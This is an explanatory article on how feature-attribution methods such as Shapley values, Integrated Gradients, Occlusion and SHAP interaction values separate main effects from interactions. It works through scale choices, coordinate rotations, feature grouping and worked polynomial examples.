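| −2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 38 points | 38 points |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 38 points | 10 points |

The three rows differ only in the starting value, yet the interaction in probabilities is positive in the top row, zero in the middle and negative in the bottom.

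*Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) derives the same pattern from a series expansion. For features centered at zero, the leading interaction term in the probability has a coefficient of −1/8 times the product of the intercept and the two slopes. The paper also simulates yes-or-no outcomes with no interaction in log-odds. When about 88% of the outcomes were positive, ordinary linear regression detected an interaction far more often than the intended error rate of 5%, and larger samples made this worse. Logistic regression kept to the 5% rate.

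Domingue and colleagues also cite a study of major depression (Coleman et al., 2020) that found a significant interaction between genetic risk and trauma with a linear model but not with a logistic one. They call such results false discoveries, which is fair if the goal is to recover a process that works in log-odds. But someone estimating how many cases to plan for needs probabilities, and the interaction matters for those because genetic risk was associated with a steeper rise in the probability of depression among people exposed to trauma.

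Survival analysis has the same problem. The hazard is the momentary risk of an event such as death, and a standard Cox model is additive in the logarithm of the hazard. Langbein and colleagues prove that the same model has interactions in the hazard itself and in the probability of survival.

Attributions depend on the scale used for the model's output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compare Shapley values for the additive score inside a classifier, the probability and the final yes-or-no decision. The sign of a feature's Shapley value and the identity of the most important feature can differ among the three. Suppose a probit model, a close relative of logistic regression, has an intercept of 1 and two features with slopes of 1, means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. By their formulas, the attributions for a person who is average on both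 features are zero on the additive scale, but 13.5 and 4.8 percentage points on the probability scale. This happens because learning that a feature is exactly average removes uncertainty, which changes the expected probability on a curved scale.

Software doesn't always make clear which scale it uses. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) notes that some implementations of TreeSHAP, a fast Shapley method for tree models, report values on the scale where effects add up rather than the scale of the prediction. In one example from *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), switching from log-odds to probabilities changed the order of the important features.

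An analyst who reports an average in log-odds also has to say whether they averaged the log-odds directly or averaged the probabilities and then converted the result to log-odds. If a prediction has log-odds of 0 or 4 with equal probability, the average log-odds is 2, but the average probability corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) calculates.

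### Coordinates

Rescaling one feature at a time, for example by replacing income with its logarithm, can turn a curve into a straight line but cannot create or remove an interaction. Mixing features can. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal features again, and define

u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x1 − x2)/√2.

The new features u and v are also independent and standard normal, and they carry exactly the same information. But they change the description of the models:

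| Model | Formula in u and v | Interaction share in x1 and x2 | Interaction share in u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = x1² + x2² | u² + v² | 0% | 0% |
| P = 2·x1·x2 | u² − v² | 100% | 0% |
| T = (x1 + x2)² | 2·u² | 50% | 0% |
| x1² − x2² | 2·u·v | 0% | 100% |

T was half curve and half interaction, and is now a curve in one variable. P changes from pure interaction to pure curves, and x1² − x2² does the reverse.

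Any model made of squares and pairwise products can be rewritten as a weighted sum of squares by rotating the coordinates. Its coefficients form a symmetric matrix, with those of the squares on the diagonal and half of each product's coefficient in the two matching places off it. The matrix's eigenvectors give the perpendicular axes of the new coordinates, and its eigenvalues are the weights. This does not extend to higher degrees in general. For example, writing x1·x2·x3 as a sum of cubes takes four directions, one more than there are coordinates.

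Some neural networks contain this kind of model. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) study bilinear layers, which compute two weighted sums of the inputs and multiply them. Each output is therefore a sum of squares and products of the inputs, and it can be rewritten using its eigenvectors as a sum of squares alone. Pearce and colleagues describe these squares as free of cross-interactions. This is true in the eigenvector coordinates, but when the inputs are pixels, a single square can still contain thousands of products of pixels.

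A small language model trained on children's stories provides a good example. One of its internal features responds to negations such as "not" and makes positive words like "good" more likely to follow. In terms of the model's other features, it works much like an AND of a negation and a negative sentiment, since neither has much effect alone. But in the eigenvector coordinates, the circuit consists mainly of two squares with weights of 0.62 and −0.66, which is nearly the pattern of P, whose weights are 1 and −1. A sentiment feature alone activates both squares about equally, so they cancel, and adding a negation strengthens the positively weighted one. The two squares had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, so this account simplifies the circuit in either set of coordinates.

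The better description depends on which coordinates are meaningful. If x1 and x2 are the incomes of two spouses, u is household income up to a constant factor, and "a curve in household income" is simpler than "two curves and an interaction". If x1 and x2 are age and blood pressure, their sum means little. Inside a neural network, there is often no obvious reason to prefer one set of directions, so we learn little from calling a computation an interaction unless the analyst specifies the directions.

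### Feature groups and engineered columns

Treating x1 and x2 as one feature turns their interaction into a main effect of the group. For the model x1·x2 + x2·x3, with independent standard normal features, the interaction share is 100% when all three features are separate. It falls to 50% if x1 and x2 are grouped and to 0% if all three are, but stays at 100% if only x1 and x3 are grouped.

A group's attribution can differ from the sum of its features' individual attributions. Shapley values divide an interaction equally among the participants, so each feature in x1·x2·x3 receives a third. If x1 and x2 count as one participant, together they receive half instead of two thirds. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proves that the group's value equals the sum of the individual values if the groups are independent and the model is additive across them. It suggests grouping features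 by origin or by dependence, but says there is no gold standard and that trying several groupings may be informative.

Categories need care because software often replaces them with several columns. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a model gives 10 for category A, 30 for B and 20 for C, and an analyst explains a B case with A as the baseline. The difference is 20. Two decision trees could implement the model:

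- One checks column A first and returns 10 if it is 1. Switching the columns one at a time then gives an interaction of +10 between columns A and B.
- The other checks column B first and returns 30 if it is 1. The interaction is then −10.

The trees' predictions differ only for a row that belongs to both A and B, which cannot exist. Treating the columns as one feature gives the right answer, which is that the category contributes 20 and there is no interaction.

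Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) show in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that the common shortcut of adding up the columns' Shapley values generally doesn't give the value of the original category. In their example, the sum often had the wrong sign, and the values of the other features changed too. They recommend treating the columns as a single participant. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also calls the shortcut a misconception and recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for grouped participants.

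Amoukou and colleagues prove that re-encoding each feature separately with a smooth one-to-one transformation doesn't change Shapley values. The proof doesn't cover sorting a feature into ranges, which discards information. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income classifier fixed and sorted age into 12 ranges. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth most important, and its attribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37. They also found that merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero, but that result is harder to interpret because they measured importance by adding up one-hot columns.

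Polynomial columns cause a similar confusion. If a dataset contains x and x² as separate columns, their product is x³, which is an interaction between columns but a curve in x. Suppose x = 2 and the baseline is 0. Changing either column alone from its baseline leaves the product at 0, and changing both gives 8, so a column-by-column analysis would label the whole effect an interaction. That analysis relies on impossible inputs, such as x = 2 with x² = 0. Conversely, a linear regression with columns for x1², x2² and x1·x2 can reproduce T exactly, yet have no curves or interactions when measured by column.

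Grouping x with x² solves part of the problem, but the column x1·x2 belongs to two features. It is cleaner to treat the model as a function of the original features and recompute every derived column whenever an original feature changes.

### Is the split arbitrary?

The distinction can still be meaningful even though P can be all interaction or all curves, because the split is definite once the analyst has stated the four choices. The functional decomposition is unique for a given reference distribution, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a similar result for a fixed baseline. They show that only one split has parts that add up to the change from the baseline, gives no interactions to features the model ignores, and meets two further conditions on when a group of features has no interaction.

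This reply is convincing, but it leaves open which choices to make. A split can be unique for a given baseline even if that baseline is inappropriate. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no baseline that represents absent features, and that baseline methods may be unsuitable for those models.

In many applications, though, the purpose of the analysis settles most of the choices. A bank that wants to explain expected losses needs to explain probabilities in terms of the facts on the application form, and to average over its own applicants. Two people who report interaction shares of 46% for exp(x1 + x2) and 0% for its logarithm disagree only if they meant to answer the same question.

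Coordinates are harder to choose inside neural networks, but some properties don't depend on that choice. Rotating the coordinates never changes the eigenvalues, which are 1 and 1 for C, 1 and −1 for P, and 2 and 0 for T. So in any rotated coordinates, T varies along only one direction, while P curves up along one direction and down along another. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for language models in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They trained networks to summarize a model's internal activity with squares and products, under different assumptions about the shape of each component. The components differed, but together they identified the same subspace of the activity.

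## What do ordinary attribution scores do with each kind of term?

Most analysts compute one attribution per feature rather than splitting a model into main effects and interactions. Each attribution method mixes the two in its own proportions. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) works out these proportions for fourteen methods.

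### Sorting the terms of a Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of polynomial terms around a chosen point, which here is the baseline. With two features and a baseline of zero, it begins

f(x1, x2) = f(0, 0) + a·x1 + b·x2 + c·x1² + d·x1·x2 + e·x2² + …

The coefficients come from the derivatives of f at the baseline. For example, a is the first derivative with respect to x1, and d is the mixed second derivative. If the baseline is not zero, the terms use each feature's difference from its baseline value instead of the feature itself.

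Deng and colleagues sort the terms by the features they contain. The independent effect of x1 is the sum of all terms that contain only x1, which are a·x1, c·x1² and the terms in higher powers of x1. This sum combines the straight and curved parts of x1's main effect, measured from a baseline. The interaction effect of a set of features is the sum of all terms that contain every feature in the set and no others. The baseline output, the independent effects and the interaction effects add up to the prediction. An attribution is a weighted sum of these effects, and attribution methods differ in the weights they use.

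Computing the effects doesn't require derivatives. Deng and colleagues prove that the interaction effect of x1 and x2 equals

f(x1, x2) − f(x1, 0) − f(0, x2) + f(0, 0),

which game theorists know as the Harsanyi dividend. Larger sets need the outputs for all their subsets, with alternating signs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn start from this formula and call its results synergy functions. In their example, the model is a + b·x1² + c·sin x2 + d·x1·x2² and the baseline is zero. Holding x2 at zero and subtracting the constant leaves b·x1², the synergy function of x1 alone. Holding x1 at zero leaves c·sin x2 in the same way, and the remainder, d·x1·x2², is the synergy function of the pair. A synergy function of several features is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline, whereas the interactions in a functional decomposition average to zero.

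### Four rules for a single term

Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and Gradient×Input are all linear, meaning the score for a sum of terms is the sum of the scores for each term. We can therefore score any polynomial by scoring its terms separately and adding the results. The rules below are for a baseline of zero.

Shapley values split a term equally among its features, whatever their exponents. They average over every order in which the features can be switched on. A term such as x1²·x2 stays at zero until the last of its features is switched on, so that feature receives the whole term, and each feature comes last equally often.

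Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves all the features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It averages the derivative with respect to each feature along the line and multiplies that average by the feature's change. For the term x1²·x2 and a baseline of zero, the derivative with respect to x1 is 2·t²·x1·x2 at a fraction t of the way along. The average of t² from 0 to 1 is one third, so multiplying by x1 gives x1 two thirds of the term. The same steps give x2 one third. In general, a feature's share is its exponent divided by the degree of the term.

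Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline and measures how much the output falls. When the baseline is zero, this removes every term containing that feature, so occlusion credits each feature in a term with the term's full value.

Gradient×Input multiplies each feature's value by the model's derivative with respect to that feature at the input. For the term x1²·x2, differentiating with respect to x1 brings down the exponent, so x1 receives x1·(2·x1·x2), or twice the term, and x2 receives the term once. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) work through the example x1 + x1·x2² in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. The Gradient×Input scores add up to x1 + 3·x1·x2², which counts the interaction term three times.

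Deng and colleagues use the term x1²·x2·x3² to compare Shapley values with Integrated Gradients. With all three features at 1, the four rules give:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient×Input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients count the term once in total. Occlusion counts it 3 times, equal to its order, and Gradient×Input counts it 5 times, equal to its degree.

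For a term with a single feature, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion all give that feature the whole term, whether it is x, x² or x³, so they don't distinguish a straight main effect from a curved one. The Gradient×Input score does depend on the power. For example, x² gets a score of 2 at x = 1, even though it has no straight-line term around a baseline of zero. Deng and colleagues describe Gradient×Input as using only the straight-line terms, but their proof expands the function around the input rather than the baseline.

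Six of the other ten methods closely follow one of these rules. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and Prediction Difference does the same with Occlusion. Grad-CAM also multiplies gradients by values, but in an inner layer of an image network. Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT Rescale and LRP-ε pass scores backward through a network one layer at a time, and correspond to Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input respectively. For most layer-by-layer methods, the theorems describe only one step between layers, so they don't guarantee that the rule holds for a whole network. Two other layer-by-layer methods, LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, can credit a feature with an interaction it isn't part of.

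Deng and colleagues checked their formulas for seven methods on models of handwritten digits, keeping only terms up to degree 2. For polynomial models of degree 2, the formulas matched the actual scores apart from small errors in numerical integration. For a neural network with smooth units, the average error was at most 2.7%. But the baseline was a randomly perturbed copy of the input, and Taylor expansions are most accurate over short distances, so the errors could be much larger for a distant baseline such as an all-black image.

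### The hundredth power

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the term x1¹⁰⁰·x2 to argue for Integrated Gradients. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 2, the output is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values give each feature half of it, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to x1 and 1/101 to x2. They find the equal split unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect, since the output responds much more strongly to x1.

This argument is weaker than it looks. From a baseline of zero, the two features are equally necessary, because setting either to zero removes the entire output. The exponent also depends on how the dataset stores the feature. Suppose x1 is never negative and the dataset stores u = x1¹⁰⁰ instead of x1. The model becomes u·x2, which makes the same predictions, but Integrated Gradients now splits the output equally. The Shapley values stay the same, as they do whenever an analyst re-encodes one feature at a time. Integrated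 Gradients measures contributions as the features grow from their baselines at a common pace, so its scores depend on how each feature is encoded.

Deng and colleagues make a related complaint that Integrated Gradients tends to favor brighter pixels in images. The model x1²·x2 + x1·x2², which is symmetric in its two features, shows how this can happen. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, Integrated Gradients gives the features 3.33 and 2.67, while Shapley values give 3 to each. x1 gets more because Integrated Gradients assigns it most of x1²·x2, the larger term. Whether this is a bias depends on whether a brighter pixel deserves more credit for being further from black. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method.

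### Identical scores from different models

The table uses the rules to compare the curve model C = x1² + x2², the product model P = 2·x1·x2, their sum T, and a model with only straight effects, L = x1 + x2. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is zero.

| Model | Change in output | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
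| C | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| P | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| T | 4 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give scores of (1, 1) for a model of straight lines, a model of curves and a model of pure interaction. Each model's output rises by 2 from the baseline, and the two features are interchangeable in its formula. Any method must return these scores if its scores add up to the change in output and it scores interchangeable features equally. Both properties are usually seen as strengths. Deng and colleagues propose three principles of faithful attribution, one of which is that a method should distribute each effect exactly once. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three but still cannot distinguish the model of curves from the model of pure interaction.

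Occlusion gives C and P different scores here, but a score of (2, 2) doesn't by itself show an interaction, because the model 2·C also receives (2, 2). To tell 2·C from P, an analyst would have to know that the output of 2·C rose by 4 and that of P by only 2. Gradient×Input separates L from C but not C from P, because it depends on the degree of the terms, and all terms in C and P have degree 2.

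The problem doesn't come from ties. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, Integrated Gradients gives the scores (4, 1) to each of these models:

- 2·x1 + x2, which has only straight main effects
- x1² + x2², which has curved main effects
- (5/16)·x1⁴·x2, which is a pure interaction from a baseline of zero

All three models get the same scores, with x1 ranked first. Shapley values would split the last model's output equally between x1 and x2, but for 1.5·x1 + x1·x2, they give x1 a score of 4 and x2 a score of 1. In that model, x2 acts only through its interaction with x1.

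Averaging over a reference distribution instead of using one baseline doesn't distinguish curved effects from interactions either. With independent standard normal features, the Shapley values at (2, 2) are (4, 4) for P and (3, 3) for C. Multiplying C by 4/3 therefore gives a model with only curved effects that has the same scores as P at that point.

A larger example comes from Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, who test their method on the function

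3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8.

Every exponent is 1, so Integrated Gradients agrees with Shapley values and Gradient×Input agrees with Occlusion. With all eight features at 1 and a baseline of zero, the rules give the following scores:

| Feature | Terms that contain it | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 3·x1·x2·x3 | 1 each | 3 each |
| x4 | x4 | 1 | 1 |
| x5 | x5 and x5·x6 | 1.5 | 2 |
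| x6 | x5·x6 and x6·x7·x8 | 0.83 | 2 |
| x7, x8 | x6·x7·x8 | 0.33 each | 1 each |

The Shapley value of x4, which acts entirely alone, equals that of x1, which has no effect unless x2 and x3 are also present. Occlusion gives x4 and x1 different scores, but it gives x4 the same score as x7 and x8, which act only through an interaction. The rankings also differ, with x4 above x6 by Shapley value and below it by Occlusion.

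Such disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Different rules for dividing interactions are one possible cause, but the choice of baseline also affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product x1·x2 at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. From a baseline of (1, 0), it gives everything to x2 and nothing to x1, because x1 has the same value in the baseline and the input. The model x2, which ignores x1, would get the same scores from that baseline.

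### What the scores still reveal

Occlusion's habit of counting an interaction several times can be useful. It counts each main effect once and each interaction as many times as its order, so

sum of Occlusion scores − change in output = sum of (order − 1) × interaction.

The excess is 0 for C and 2 for P, and in both cases it equals the interaction at (1, 1). For the eight-feature function, the Occlusion scores add up to 16 and the output changes by 7. The excess of 9 comes from the first term (2 × 3), x5·x6 (1) and the last term (2 × 1). This check takes one run of the model per feature, plus one at the input and one at the baseline. For 50 features that is 52 runs, far fewer than one per pair. But it doesn't identify the features that interact, and it gives more weight to interactions among many features.

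Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel. At an input of all ones, the model x1·x2 − x3·x4 has Occlusion scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and its output is the same as at the baseline, so the excess is zero. The additive model x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 has the same scores and output, so an analyst couldn't tell the two models apart from this input alone. Raising x1 to 2 gives the first model an excess of 1 but leaves the additive model's excess at zero. By the uniqueness result of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, a sum of different synergy functions is zero at every input only if each of them is zero. An excess of zero at every possible input therefore means that the model is additive, but a dataset covers only some of those inputs.

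Comparing methods can serve as a second check. From the same baseline, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion agree on any smooth additive model, so if they disagree on a smooth model by more than numerical error, that model has an interaction. Agreement between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients alone doesn't rule out an interaction, since they also agree on P. Comparing Integrated Gradients with Gradient×Input doesn't help find interactions, because the ratio of their scores for a single term is the term's degree.

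One feature's scores across many inputs give much more information than its score for a single prediction. Butler and colleagues' statement that attributions alone cannot reveal an interaction is true of Shapley values or Integrated Gradients for a single prediction, but it is too strong for a whole dataset, as one of their own formulas shows. In an additive model, a feature's Integrated Gradients score is its main effect at the current value minus its main effect at the baseline, so the values of the other features make no difference. The same is true of Shapley values. Plotting the scores of x1 against x1 therefore gives a curve with no scatter, and its shape shows whether the effect is straight.

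In C, both methods give x1 a score of x1², so the plot is a parabola. In P the score is x1·x2, so the points scatter vertically. At x1 = 1, the score is always 1 in C but equals x2 in P, which is negative half the time. Conversely, if every feature's score depends only on that feature's own value, and the scores always add up to the change in output, then the output is a sum of single-feature functions and the model is additive. Seeing the scatter requires inputs with similar values of x1 and different values of x2, which may be missing from the data if the features are strongly correlated.

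A global ranking averages the absolute scores, which discards all of this. With standard normal features and a baseline of zero, the average absolute Shapley value is 1 for each feature in C and 0.64 for each feature in P. Multiplying P by 1.57 removes even this difference.

The scores of the other features in the same prediction can help too. Oh trained a classifier on SHAP quantities to predict how a feature acts. One task was to tell apart features that others can replace from features that others can switch off. Using only a feature's own SHAP value, the classifier's accuracy was 0.59, close to chance, and splitting that value into main-effect and interaction parts raised it only to 0.66. Adding the total SHAP value of the other features raised it to 0.96. This is not a general solution, though, because the same addition raised accuracy across all his categories only from 0.76 to 0.78.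 Scores for pairs of features measure interactions more directly.

### ReLU networks and decision trees

The Taylor account assumes that the model has derivatives of every order and that its expansion around the baseline is still accurate at the input. Many models don't meet these conditions. A ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph has a kink at zero. A decision tree's output jumps from one constant value to another.

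The ReLU model max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is flat around a baseline of zero, so every term of its Taylor expansion there is zero, yet its output at (1, 1) is 1. The formula with four outputs still gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, a pure interaction at that input. It follows that the Shapley values are one half each, the Occlusion scores are 1 each, and the Occlusion excess is 1. In a ReLU network, all curves and interactions come from the kinks, because the function is linear between them. Baniecki and colleagues note that, for this reason, interaction methods based on second derivatives give zero in standard ReLU networks.

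Deng and colleagues suggest studying softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to understand ReLU networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest something similar and add that such approximations can be as close as one likes. But smoothness doesn't guarantee that the Taylor series converges for every input. The series for softplus around zero converges only for inputs between −π and π, and making softplus steeper, so that it follows ReLU more closely, narrows that range. A better approximation of the network therefore has a less useful Taylor expansion, and there is no reason to expect stable exponents in the limit.

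Integrated Gradients requires less smoothness than a Taylor expansion. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), its scores add up to the change in output if the function has bounded slopes and is differentiable at almost every point of the path. A ReLU network meets these conditions when the path only crosses kinks, but may not when the path runs along one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the derivatives don't exist anywhere on the path and Integrated Gradients is undefined.

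*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that Gradient×Input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline when a network's output scales in proportion to its input, as it does in a ReLU network without constant (bias) terms. In such a network, the Gradient×Input scores add up to the output even when there are curved effects or interactions, so a matching total is not evidence that the effects are straight.

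Suppose a tree returns 1 if x1 and x2 both exceed 0.5 and returns 0 otherwise. Its derivatives are zero everywhere except at the jumps, so Gradient×Input gives (0, 0) at (1, 1) even though the output has risen from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores if one ignores the single point where the path crosses the jump. Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5) and Occlusion gives (1, 1), the correct results for an interaction of 1. Degree has no meaning in a tree, but order still does, because it depends only on which features have to be present together. A curved main effect in a tree is a staircase, which an analyst can trace by varying one feature while keeping the others at their baselines.

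## Which scores and plots isolate interactions?

To find out which features act jointly, an analyst can score pairs of features or plot how one feature's effect varies across data points. Nearly all the common tools distinguish the curve model C = x1² + x2² from the product model P = 2·x1·x2. They work less well for interactions among three or more features, and few show whether a main effect is straight or curved.

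### SHAP interaction values

According to Oh, who compares such scores on fitted models, those based on Shapley values form the largest group for individual predictions. The best known are SHAP interaction values, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced together with a fast algorithm for tree models. They fill a square table with one row and one column per feature. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) gives the formula for the cell of x1 and x2:

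φ12 = sum over S of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 2)! / (2·(n − 1)!)] × [f(S, 1, 2) − f(S, 1) − f(S, 2) + f(S)].

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of the other features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. A simpler way to get the same number is to compute the Shapley value of x1 with x2 always present, subtract its value with x2 always absent, and halve the result. The other half goes into the mirror-image cell, in row x2 and column x1. The diagonal cell for x1 holds its ordinary Shapley value minus the other cells in its row, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) calls this remainder the main effect.

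At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the tables for C, P and their sum T are:

| | C: x1 | C: x2 | P: x1 | P: x2 | T: x1 | T: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **x2** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C is diagonal and P is off-diagonal, although both models have ordinary Shapley values of (1, 1).

The diagonal is less reliable as a measure of single-feature effects when three features interact. Suppose the model is x1·x2·x3, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. The Shapley value of x1 is 1/2 when x2 is present, because the model is then x1·x3, and 0 when x2 is absent. This difference of 1/2 is split equally between the pair's two cells in the matrix, so each is 1/4. The same holds for x1 and x3. The ordinary Shapley value of x1 is 1/3, so its diagonal cell is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6, even though switching on x1 alone from the baseline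 doesn't change the prediction.

The error grows with the number of features. For a product of k features that all equal 1, each diagonal cell is 1/k − 1/2. With ten features, the supposed main effects add up to −4 and the pair cells to 5, even though the output is 1 and the model has no main effects or pairwise interactions relative to a baseline of zero. Real main effects can also disappear from the diagonal. If we add (x1 + x2 + x3)/6 to the three-way product, every diagonal cell at (1, 1, 1) becomes zero.

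Plotting the diagonal values of x1 against x1 for many data points helps reveal interactions among three or more features. Without such interactions, the diagonal value depends only on x1, so the points form a clean curve. Any vertical scatter comes from these interactions.

### Other ways to score pairs

SHAP interaction values come from the Shapley interaction index of cooperative game theory. That index gives each pair the whole difference and leaves the Shapley values of single features unchanged, so it counts interactions more than once. In P, it gives 1 to each feature and 2 to the pair, a total of 4 for an output of 2. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) found that this overcounting can amplify interactions or give them seemingly incorrect signs. SHAP interaction values correct the total by subtracting the excess from the diagonal, which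 is why a feature with no effect of its own ends up at −1/6.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) extends the same idea to larger sets with n-Shapley values (also called k-SII). These are Shapley values when n = 1 and SHAP interaction values when n = 2. When n equals the number of features, they give a full functional decomposition, in which the three-way product has a score of 1 for the triple and 0 everywhere else. The full version is exact, but it needs the output for every subset of features, more than a million for 20 features.

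Dhamdhere and colleagues define a Shapley–Taylor index of order 2, in which a feature's own score is the change in output from switching on that feature alone. To score a pair, they put the features in random order, switch on every feature that comes before both members of the pair, and measure the pair's joint effect at that point. The score is the average over all orders. In x1·x2·x3, the pair x1 and x2 has a joint effect only if x3 comes before both, which happens in a third of the orders. Each pair therefore gets 1/3 and each feature gets 0.

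*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fits a formula with single-feature and pair terms to the model's outputs over all subsets of features, and requires it to be exact when none or all of the features are present. For the three-way product, suppose each feature gets a and each pair gets b. The total must be 1, so 3a + 3b = 1. The formula then predicts a with one feature present and 2a + b with two, while the model returns 0 in both cases. The best fit is a = −1/6 and b = 1/2, which predicts −1/6 with one feature and 1/6 with two. So here −1/6 is a fitting error, which arises because the formula has no term for a three-way interaction.

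All these indices agree on C, and all except the original Shapley interaction index also agree on P, because neither model has an interaction among more than two features. They differ on larger products:

| Index, limited to pairs | Three-way product: each feature | Three-way product: each pair | Four-way product: each feature | Four-way product: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
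| n-Shapley values (n = 2) | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

Only Shapley–Taylor gives single features the correct score of zero. But Tsai and colleagues object that it favors the largest sets it can score at the expense of smaller ones, which can be a serious problem. Suppose a model returns 1 if x1 and at least one of nine other features are present, and 0 otherwise. Adding x1 raises the output by 1 in almost every context, but Shapley–Taylor gives it a score of 0 because adding it when no other feature is present does nothing. The n-Shapley value is 0.4 and the Faith-Shap score is 0.65. Zero is the right score if the analyst wants the effect of x1 alone, but not if they want a summary of its usual effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly recommend choosing a method by purpose, and suggest methods like Shapley–Taylor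 for finding strong interactions of one particular size.

None of these scores separates straight effects from curved ones in a single prediction. Tsai and colleagues exclude "self-interactions" such as x1·x1 from their definition and count them toward the feature itself. The straight model L = x1 + x2 therefore has the same table of scores as C at (1, 1).

### Second derivatives and Integrated Hessians

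The Hessian is a table of a model's second derivatives, with each feature's own second derivative on the diagonal and the mixed derivatives elsewhere. C's Hessian has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, P's has 0s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere, and T's has 2s in every cell. L's has 0s in every cell, so the Hessian also distinguishes straight effects from curved ones.

A second derivative describes only the immediate neighborhood of one input. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) trained a network to return a high value if exactly one of two features is on. The network is flat around all four possible inputs, so its second derivatives there are zero even though the two features interact strongly.

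Janizek and colleagues deal with the flat regions by averaging along the path from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice: once to attribute the output to the features, and again to attribute each of those scores to the features. For two different features and a baseline of zero, this gives

Γ12 = x1·x2 × (average of s·t·∂²f/∂x1∂x2, taken at the point s·t·x),

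where s and t each run from 0 to 1. ReLU networks have no usable second derivatives, so Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with softplus, without retraining. A steeper softplus stays closer to the original network but takes more computation, because their bound on the number of steps along the path grows with the square of the steepness.

The second round of attribution wrongly assigns part of an interaction to main effects. Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of x1·x2 in P, and applying it again divides that score equally between x1 and x2. At (1, 1), every cell in the table for P is therefore 1/2, which assigns half of a pure interaction to main effects. Larger exponents can make this error worse. By the formula that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive, the fraction assigned to the main effect of x1 is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, squared. In x1⁹·x2, that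 is (9/10)², or 81%. The main effect of x2 receives 1%, which leaves only 18% for the interaction.

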